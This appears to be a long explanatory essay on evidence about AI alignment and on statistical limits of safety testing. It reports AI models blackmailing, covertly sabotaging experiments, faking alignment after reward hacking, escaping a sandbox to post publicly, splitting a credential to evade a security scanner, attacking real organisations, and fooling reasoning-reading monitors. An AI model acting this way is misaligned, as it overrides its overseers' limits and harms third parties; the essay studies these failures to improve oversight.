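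In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often the model acted badly in three tests involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training data | Amount of text (tokens) | Bad behaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists a temptation like the one in the test | 30 million | 15% |
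| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The most efficient data, the advice conversations, looked the least like the test. In them the user, rather than the AI, is tempted to break a rule or get round oversight, and the AI only gives advice. The quality of that advice mattered a great deal. As a last step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, a document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped that step, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%.

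Anthropic also runs a broader automated audit for misbehaviour in many other simulated situations. Training on cases like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on test-like cases, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. A company that trains on its own test can therefore stop the test from detecting misbehaviour without removing most of that misbehaviour.

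Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem was a gap in training, because nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was conversations without tools. They suggest that in an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction in which AI behaves badly. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a small model, the benefits of such documents survived later reinforcement learning.

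This is good evidence that safety training can transfer, since advising someone in a chat is quite different from acting alone with access to email. But most of the experiments used small and mid-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence of how the methods will work at larger scale. The remedy also depended on recognising a good answer, which is fairly easy in cases such as deciding whether to blackmail an engineer.

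### Cheating that spreads

An earlier Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), found a case in which safety training transferred badly. The researchers studied reward hacking, in which a model games its training score, for example by making a program's tests report success without solving the problem. They gave a model documents describing such tricks, then trained it on real Anthropic coding tasks where the tricks worked.

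The model learned to cheat, as the researchers had expected. It also began to do things that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users, pretending to be aligned and trying to sabotage the code of the research project studying it. The researchers then gave it standard safety training, based on chat-like prompts. Afterwards it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agent tasks, so testing it only in conversation would have missed the remaining problem.

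Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, which stopped it from spreading into other bad behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues also found that variety helps. Claude improved faster on the blackmail-style tests when they added tool descriptions to chat-based training tasks, even though the tools were of no use in those tasks.

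Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that a model's good answers about described scenarios are poor evidence of how it would behave as an agent. In a questionnaire, a model might read that its developer will replace it tomorrow, then choose between two answers about whether it would secretly copy itself. A working agent would have to piece the same facts together from office chat about lunch, a cheerful email about the new version and a folder of instructions, with no set answers to choose from. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think much alignment training has the same weakness.

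They call their evidence preliminary. The success of the advice data counts against a strong version of their view, because training on text alone changed what agents did. However, the tests that showed this made the temptation obvious to the agent.

### Teams of agents

Developers increasingly assign one job to several agents. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) found that such teams could get more done than a single agent but behave less well. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) investigated why, using five Claude models.

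In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and any patient with sepsis the program missed would die. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. They could not meet both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the final test had sepsis, and even treating just 27 of them and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

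Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model, and repeated most combinations about 30 times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

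More capable models do not always make worse teams. In a second task, agents wrote a program to recommend news articles, and the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer who had tested Mythos Preview teams only on the news task would have had no warning of the problem on the sepsis task.

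Much of the teams' trouble on the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility. Each coder worked on one part, and teams were less likely than single agents to run the whole program on real data, notice that it would harm patients or try to fix it. Across the five models, the share of cases caught was about 24 points higher for single agents than for teams. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and attempted a fix, the difference shrank to about 4 points. This explanation fit the news task less well.

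Neither peer review among the agents nor a group chat reliably helped. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and give one coder authority over the safety of the whole program, including permission to change anyone's files. This brought the teams back to the single agents' level on the sepsis task, and close to it on the news task for every model except Opus 4.6.

The study treats the single agent's choice as correct, although the agents faced a real conflict between cost and safety. Its results are about negligence, and no agent had aims of its own. The results still show that testing each member of a team separately can miss a large fault. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real cyberattack in which an agent justified continuing by pointing to what its peers had done.

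### A model that kept trying

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model it had built to work alone for very long periods had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began using the model for other work, it showed several kinds of bad behaviour that the company's tests before this limited release had not revealed.

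OpenAI staff asked the model to improve a public benchmark for training small language models and to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The benchmark's rules asked entrants to submit results to a public website. The sandbox blocked public posting, and earlier models had given up at that point. This model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and posted the results publicly. OpenAI soon withdrew the submission. The episode did little harm, but OpenAI could not undo it, because other entrants had already seen the method and a series of later record-breaking entries built on it.

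On another occasion, a security scanner stopped the model from using a login credential to look at other entrants' private solutions. The model split the credential into two pieces so that the scanner wouldn't detect it. It described this openly in its comments to the user and in its reasoning. Many of its steps would have looked acceptable individually, so a system that approved or blocked one action at a time could miss their combined effect.

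OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks and added a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions and can stop the task. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks.

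Here the correction argument worked as its supporters say it should. The company released the model to few people, noticed the faults while they did little harm, and repaired them. But the tests had failed because the model was more persistent than its predecessors, and that persistence also made it useful. The repairs didn't end the wider problem. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that on 21 July, a day after publishing this account, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. OpenAI's pause in September followed another escape.

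### Mistaking the internet for a simulation

Anthropic's own incidents took place during security exercises. An outside partner had built fictional companies for Claude models to break into, each with a hidden piece of text to find. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In four incidents, models entered the systems of real organisations.

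Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 outside computers installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies checking new software. The model then used login details from one of these companies to enter its database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as its fictional target, copied users' data and deleted a record. An unreleased research model broke into another organisation's system. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the exercise, but a fault in the software running the model kept it from stopping. It then attacked an outside system.

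These models explained what they saw in different ways. Opus 4.7 wrote that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. The research model tested whether the internet was real and decided it was a complete replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran that moment.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that everything was simulated. To test whether it could have identified the system as real, Anthropic showed the evidence to fresh copies of the model, one piece at a time. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's written reasoning had clearly treated evidence as a sign of a real system in only about 1% of its steps.

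Anthropic also reran parts of the incident with altered evidence. When it added stronger signs that the situation was real just before the model committed to publishing the package, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at around 45%. Only an unmistakable statement that it was on the public internet made the model drop the plan every time. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it in 90% of reruns if the reminder came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier.

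Opus 4.7 responded to a different kind of evidence. More proof that the company was real made no difference, but a notice forbidding access cut its rate of interacting with the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining interactions were reads. A direct message from the operator cut the rate to zero. A safeguard designed around one model's mistake might therefore do little to prevent the other's.

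In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September it thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, which favoured whatever let the model continue, and to recklessness in pursuing the task. It found no attempt at concealment and no goals beyond the exercise. Each model worked alone in these incidents, but the Cooperative AI Foundation reports that in separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, copies of Mythos 5 coordinated with other agents across test runs. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

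The safety checks before release had missed all this. Anthropic had never run an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. It had also left some safety tasks out of Mythos 5's training, including impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for giving up. Employees preferred the version trained without them, and its slightly worse safety scores were within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic now calls the decision a mistake. A later experiment with more of these tasks produced less biased reasoning, though the company has not found a single root cause.

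An AI monitor that read the model's reasoning as well as its actions would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident too. It flagged only about 1% of the actions because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. When it saw the actions without the reasoning, it flagged about half. The same mistake had got past two layers of protection that were supposed to be separate.

There are few incidents to learn from, and Anthropic relied on AI graders for much of the analysis, though METR is investigating independently. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no similar cases as serious, so this behaviour was rare in its records. But those records contain few long, impossible tasks in which the agent could reach the outside world, and such tasks could become more common as agents get more work.

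### Tests that models recognise

As Kokotajlo's space capsule illustrates, a model that recognises a test may act differently outside it, so tests can understate or overstate how often it misbehaves. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real. Testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2% when the true rate is 10%. Now suppose the model misbehaves in 30% of the tests it recognises, because it thinks nothing is at stake, and never otherwise. Testers will measure 24% when the true rate is zero. They can't tell which correction to make unless they know which tests the model recognises and how it responds to them.

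Anthropic ran into the second problem when it tried to recreate the incidents. In simulated exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so these rates may overstate the danger in real use. But Mythos 5 had also written that its surroundings were simulated when it was on the real internet. A model that behaves well whenever it thinks the stakes are real is therefore safe only if it can tell when they are.

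Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied the first problem, good behaviour that depends on being graded, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in its training, before any safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described graders who reward finishing a task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who demand honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. A model that valued honesty for its own sake would behave similarly in both cases.

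Beliefs about what the grader wanted made little difference to honesty in the early version of o3 but a large difference in the late version. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. Whether it kept the promise depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues point out that such a model could score highly on alignment tests simply because it had inferred that they reward honesty. They studied unfinished models, so the result doesn't measure the behavior of any model OpenAI released.

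*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in a simulated AI laboratory where an agent objects to an experiment and its managers overrule it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. The other 11 models intervened covertly only once in 220 runs combined, although many interfered openly.

Gemini wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, so its stated suspicion made little visible difference. Twenty runs are too few to settle whether suspicion affects sabotage, and a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Lynch and colleagues also searched for scenarios likely to produce failures and tailored some details to particular models, so the rates don't rank companies' models by safety. The scenario does show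 that researchers could still find new failures after Anthropic had largely fixed the blackmail.

### Whether the hard part is still ahead

Some researchers think current alignment methods are nearly good enough. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job in December 2025 because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He argues that models learn a great deal about human values from human writing, and that developers can fail many times and still recover. He doesn't expect any new model to gain a decisive strategic advantage, because training is so expensive and progress has been so smooth. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, who runs a programme at a British government research agency, put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 5–8%, down from 40–50%, even if there is no further progress on alignment.

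Evan Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that tests whether alignment methods fail. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he calls most current language models pretty well aligned. He would find it hard to choose between what the model Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what a typical person would want. He would expect developers to succeed if alignment only required training away bad behaviour that is easy to detect. But he thinks the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than the people responsible for them, and that researchers have hardly begun to face it.

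Hubinger also worries about training on long tasks in the real world, since gathering power and resources helps with many of them. A reader of the essay replied that it would take very strong training pressure to overcome the benign habits models learn from human text, and that today's AI is evidence that intelligence needn't look like ruthless optimisation. The behaviour of the long-running OpenAI model partly supports both views. Training for persistence made it evade restrictions, but it told its user what it was doing.

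Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, is more hopeful than Hubinger. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) acknowledges that early models with heavy reinforcement learning cheated on tests and deceived people, but he thinks the problem increasingly looks solvable. Even so, he told Transformer that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman. Greenblatt said that methods for overseeing stronger AI had worked better than he expected, but that a lot would start to break once models were far beyond human ability.

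Some of that has already happened in mathematics, since human mathematicians had failed for decades to resolve the Erdős conjecture. But people can check a proof even if they couldn't have found it. Hubinger is concerned about work that nobody can check as reliably, such as a plan for running a company or a method for aligning the next model.

The incidents of summer 2026 happened after Garriga-Alonso and Dalrymple stated these views. They make it harder to believe that ordinary safety training is enough, but they don't refute the hope that developers can learn from failures, since Anthropic and OpenAI did learn from theirs. They also have little bearing on Garriga-Alonso's claim that no new model will gain a decisive strategic advantage. If that claim is right, misaligned models could keep causing trouble without people ever facing a critical try.

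None of the tested systems is known to have been able to disempower humanity, so the experiments can't provide a failure rate for a system that could. They can show that some methods are already unreliable. If chat-based training doesn't control an agent with a code editor, a developer has no good reason to trust it with an agent that could take over. Successes are harder to generalize, because a method may keep working when a model moves from advice to action and then fail at the next change, just as Mythos Preview teams did well on news but badly on sepsis.

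In the experiments, people could also understand what the models had done, agree that it was wrong and retrain them, which might not always be possible. Even then, Anthropic needed about six weeks after its first report to conclude that it shouldn't have taken Mythos 5's word about its own beliefs, although the model had not tried to hide anything and the company had the full record of its actions and reasoning.

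## What a record without disasters can prove

People who cite AI's record without disasters as a reason for calm are making a statistical argument. Decades ago, when computers began to fly aircraft and shut down nuclear reactors, engineers worked out how strong such arguments are. They found that a long run without failures is good evidence that failures are uncommon but poor evidence that they are extremely rare.

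### Running without a failure

A common requirement for critical equipment on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how anyone could show that a computer met a requirement like this. They started from the best news that testing can bring, which is that the system has run for a time t0 and never failed. Their calculation has four steps:

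1. Assume that the system fails at a constant average rate of λ (the Greek letter lambda) failures per hour. Its chance of running for t hours without a failure is then e^(−λt).
2. Before the test, treat every possible failure rate as equally plausible.
3. After t0 hours without a failure, weight each rate by e^(−λt0), the chance that a system with that rate would have come through the test.
4. Use these weights to average the chance of running for a further t hours. The result is t0/(t0 + t).

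If t equals t0, the result is 1/2. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of failing before it reaches 2,000. It has a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000 hours and about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. For an even chance that it will run another billion hours, testers would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing, or about 114,000 years.

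AI companies can accumulate hours much faster than this suggests, because many copies of a model run at once. If people use a chatbot for a total of 100 million hours a week, it reaches a billion hours in ten weeks. A billion hours without a disaster is strong evidence about faults that could appear in any ordinary conversation, but much weaker evidence about situations that rarely or never came up. The count starts again when the company replaces the model, unless the company can show that the new model behaves like the old one.

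### Belief before the test

Littlewood and Strigini concede that complete ignorance is an unrealistic starting point, since engineers usually have some reason to trust what they have built. So they also ask how much trust an engineer would need beforehand. In one of their examples, a system must have an even chance of running for a million hours, and it has passed a test of 1,000 hours. An engineer who ends up with the required 50% confidence must have started with about 46%, so the test added only about four percentage points and nearly all of the confidence had to exist before it.

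Strong assurance therefore has to come mostly from knowledge that people had before the test. A bridge builder has a well-tested theory of how structures behave and can make the bridge strong enough to carry several times its expected load. Software has no such margin, because a program can fail on one particular combination of inputs and work on all the similar ones. Handling a heavy load is weak evidence that it will handle an unusual input. Mathematical proofs help, but they apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real world.

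Several kinds of evidence together justify more confidence than any one of them alone. Littlewood and Strigini think that the gain is modest and that the combined evidence would still often fall far short of what the most critical systems need.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the question in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They judged their basic message still valid, although faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. With longer tests, the doubt is instead about whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the results is correct. AI developers can also run enormous numbers of simulated tests, but they have the further problem that models sometimes recognise them as tests. Littlewood and Strigini added that they had never set a fixed limit on what engineers can prove. The limit depends on the system and on how much people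 know about similar systems, and they still know little about advanced AI.

### Ten successful generations

A company might reply that it has more than one model's record to go on, because its methods have produced one safe model after another. To assess this argument, Littlewood and Strigini treat each use of a development method as an independent trial with the same unknown chance of success, and again assume no prior knowledge of that chance. If the method has succeeded n times out of n, Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it succeeds next time.

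After ten successful generations of AI models, the formula gives an 11/12 chance that the next one succeeds and a 1 in 12 chance that it fails. The same assumptions give only an 11/21 chance, or about 52%, that the next ten generations all succeed. A 1 in 12 chance of failure may be acceptable for a product whose failures a company can repair.

These figures are pessimistic for anyone with good independent reasons to trust the method. An engineer who is already 99.9% sure of success will still be about 99.9% sure after ten successes, but almost all of that confidence comes from the earlier reasons.

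In other ways the figures are too favorable. The calculation defines a success as a product that met its safety target, and a product can miss that target without having had an accident. A model with a 5% chance of causing a disaster while in use would avoid one 95% of the time, and its record would then look the same as a safe model's. A company that counts ten generations without an accident as ten successes may be including some that missed the target but were lucky.

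The calculation also assumes that the next product is like the earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. They ask how similar building a system that lands an aircraft automatically is to building one that controls it throughout the flight. A company would need to answer the same question about its chatbots and the first AI that could take over.

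### Improving a product step by step

Outside software, engineers can sometimes make an ordinary product extremely reliable by redesigning the part that fails most often, testing the new part and leaving everything else alone. Littlewood and Strigini accept that a series of such improvements could produce ultra-high reliability if each version stays in use long enough to build up a convincing record. These are the best conditions for the small-steps argument, but it can still fail because strengthening one part of a structure sometimes shifts the strain to another part that can't bear it.

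Software is harder to improve this way because a repair can introduce a new fault of any severity. After each repair, programmers need another long run without failures before they can be confident that the program is even as reliable as it was before. There is evidence that the reliability of some large systems eventually levels off because the next repair is as likely to do harm as good.

Repairs also bring diminishing returns, because faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early and the rest take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose programmers removed faults during testing. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about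 once in every 5,000 years of running.

Trial and error therefore leaves mostly rare faults. People can tolerate these if each does limited harm, but years of successful repairs may have done nothing to fix one that could cause an existential catastrophe.

Littlewood and Strigini say that for stepwise improvement to be convincing, the interactions among a system's parts should be simple and well understood. Neural networks don't fit this description well. Retraining can change many parameters at once, and the effects can spread to other behaviours. For example, an Anthropic model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also tried to sabotage research. A company that corrects one behaviour therefore can't assume the others are unchanged.

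### The rule of three

Developers often test a model on a fixed number of separate prompts or tasks instead of running it for a length of time. Statisticians have a simple rule for such tests when they find no failures.

If a model fails each test independently with probability p, its chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n tests with no failures. A model with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. For small p, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This approximation is called the rule of three.

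| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Thirty thousand tests without a failure are consistent with up to 100,000 failures in a billion uses, though the true number could be zero. If each failure is a rude or mistaken answer, the company can release the model, collect the failures and correct them. If a single failure could end humanity, even the last row of the table isn't good enough. To show that the expected number of failures in a billion uses is no more than 0.01, a company would need about 300 billion tests without a failure.

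In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) expect events that developers never saw during testing to become prominent in public use, simply because people use the models so much.

The rule also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of later use. Suppose one use in a thousand involves a kind of situation the testers left out. A billion uses will include a million of these, and a clean test record gives no upper limit on how many of those will go wrong. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), distribution shift can make catastrophic failures significantly more common, whether attackers cause it or it arises by accident.

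### Forecasting behaviour that tests have not found

The rule of three uses only the number of passes and failures, which wastes information. A language model's answers vary, so a model that refuses a dangerous request once might comply at least once if someone repeated the request 10,000 times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this risk with a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces a given bad behaviour. They use the highest probabilities found in a small test to forecast the highest in a much larger one.

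The forecast uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. They fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line gives a forecast for rarer and riskier queries than any in the test.

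Suppose, for illustration, that the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 (one in a million), and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line holds, it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. A developer who had never observed a bad answer could then predict that the riskiest query in 10,000 would produce the bad behaviour about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 60.

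Jones and colleagues tried the method on Claude models from 2024. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, they had a model write 100,000 queries designed to draw out harmful information. They then used a small sample of the queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of the rest would be. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

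Across a wider range of test and deployment sizes, 72% of the method's forecasts of the riskiest query were correct to within a factor of ten. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off, though mostly for very small probabilities. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a developer feel safe. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

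The researchers also studied choices that a misaligned AI might make, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions giving a model different jobs and personalities, and forecast the highest chance that any of these would lead the model to pick the bad answer to a multiple-choice question. The forecasts were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 in the harder cases, where no instructions in the small test had made the bad answer the more likely one. The researchers caution that a model's answers to such questions may not reflect how it behaves on open-ended tasks.

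This improves on counting failures, but it assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as those in use. Jones and colleagues state this assumption openly, and they point out that attackers adapt to a model and that users find new tasks for it. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test would also violate the assumption. They tested forecasts over a factor of at most a thousand. Going from 900 queries to a billion means extrapolating over a factor of about a million, and nobody can check the answer in advance.

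Later studies have extended the approach. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts for unseen queries, although the unseen set was only a little more than twice the size of the test set and consisted of paraphrases of the same 309 requests. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proposes training agents so that a small set of tasks is enough to forecast their worst failures. It also notes that some accurate alternatives steer a system towards rare failures to count them, and that producing many failures this way may itself be dangerous if they are severe. If the AI could take over, even one such failure would be unacceptable.

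All these methods need a measurable tendency to extrapolate from, such as a model giving a harmful answer once in a million attempts. A model that would seize power only once it could succeed might show no such tendency in any earlier test.

### Safeguards that fail together

When engineers can't show that one system is reliable enough, they often add others. Under British guidance for nuclear plants, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, assessors were never to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more protection had to have separate safety systems. Two systems that each failed once in 10,000 demands would both fail on only one demand in 100 million, provided their failures were independent.

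*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies this idea to AI. A single safeguard that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% risk. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of one in ten billion if their failures are independent and any one of them is enough to prevent disaster. If they always fail together, the risk is 10%, the same as with only one of them.

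Reality usually lies between these extremes. In experiments that Littlewood and Strigini describe, separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Using several versions together improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so programs written separately still tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose two programs each fail on 1% of inputs. If the failures were independent, both would fail on 0.01%. But if all the failures occur among the hardest 2% of inputs, where each program independently fails half the time, both will fail on 0.5%, fifty times as often.

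Dung and Mai examined seven ways of aligning AI and asked which of seven conditions could defeat each one. Three of these methods cost little and fit easily into the way companies already train models. They are training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker model's judgements to train a stronger one. Five of the seven conditions could defeat all three:

- AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
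- Models start pretending to be aligned early in training.
- Training on a narrow bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely.
- Judging a piece of work turns out to be not much easier than doing it.
- Models generalize from their alignment training in dangerous ways.

A company that used all three methods would have fewer independent layers of protection than it seemed to. Other combinations look better, such as debate between AI systems and representation engineering, which finds and adjusts the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai think debate could expose a model that was only pretending to be aligned. Debate would fail if the systems colluded, but collusion would not affect representation engineering. Both methods could still fail if alignment training generalized badly. The methods with the fewest shared weaknesses would probably make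 AI less capable or much more expensive to train, so companies in a race have little reason to choose them.

Dung and Mai call their theoretical analysis highly exploratory. They judged whether a condition could make a method fail, without measuring how often the methods fail together. But a real incident suggests that safeguards can share a mistake. When Claude Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation, a monitor reading its reasoning would probably have accepted the same conclusion.

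Good records for individual safeguards don't rule out a shared weakness. Suppose ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time in ordinary conditions, independently of one another, but there is a 1% chance that the next model will be deceptive in a way that defeats them all. The total risk is then about 1%, which is 100 million times the risk from independent failures alone. An eleventh safeguard with the same weakness would not reduce that risk. Tests on current models would not reveal the problem unless one of those models was already deceptive in that way.

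### The anthropic shadow

Humanity cannot have a record of its own extinction, however carefully it keeps records. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom point out in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) that observers can only find that their species has survived so far, whether it has been safe or extremely lucky.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes people underestimate the worst risks. The anthropic shadow is their name for the part of the past that nobody could observe, because the events in it would have prevented observers from existing. ("Anthropic" here refers to the existence of observers and has nothing to do with the AI company.)

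They illustrate the effect with a giant volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. In 50% of possible histories there is no eruption, in 5% there is an eruption and people survive it, and in 45% nobody is left. Among the histories with survivors, only 5 in 55, or 1 in 11, contain an eruption. The true chance of an eruption, 50%, is 5.5 times as high.

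The gap grows as the event becomes deadlier. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that if an event would certainly kill everyone, people should have no confidence in estimates of its probability based on history. They criticise a well-known argument that particle accelerators are safe because cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and Moon with more energy for about 4.5 billion years. They reply that if such collisions could destroy a planet, nobody would be left on the destroyed planets to notice. They write mainly about natural disasters, but the same reasoning would make humanity's survival so far worthless as evidence about the risk of extinction from AI.

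Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this is a mistake, because what people should believe depends on the evidence they have. It doesn't matter in itself that they could not have had different evidence.

To show this, Thomas imagines Jack, who lives on Earth after many generations of possible volcanic eruptions, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where the eruptions can't hurt her. Both know Earth's full history. Jill would have survived a fatal eruption on Earth, so the anthropic shadow doesn't affect her, and she can conclude from a long history with few eruptions that eruptions are rare. The only relevant difference between them is that Jack knows he is Jack and Jill knows she is Jill, which isn't evidence about volcanoes, so Jack should draw the same conclusion as Jill.

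On this view, the factor of 5.5 comes from only part of the evidence. Suppose Jack finds two eruptions in 22 periods and compares an eruption chance of 1 in 2 per period with one of 1 in 11. As before, humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption.

- Humanity's survival through all 22 periods is about 79,000 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 11.
- Given that humanity survived, finding exactly two eruptions is about 15 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 2, because survivors tend to come from histories with unusually few eruptions.
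- Together, the evidence favours 1 in 11 by about 5,000 to 1. Two heads in 22 flips of a coin would favour a 1 in 11 chance of heads by exactly as much.

Survivors see fewer eruptions than the true chance would suggest, as Ćirković and colleagues argue, but survival is also evidence that the chance is low. In a long record, the two effects cancel out. Thomas calls ignoring the evidence from survival a form of base-rate neglect, like judging a medical test result without considering how common the disease is.

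Whether the past had observers can still matter. A researcher who studies only centenarians learns little about whether their diet prevents heart attacks, because anyone who died young of a heart attack would not be in the study. The researcher would learn a lot by choosing the same people at random in their youth and seeing them all reach 100. Thomas thinks Jack's evidence about eruptions is more like the second study, since a long history without extinction would be unlikely if eruptions were common.

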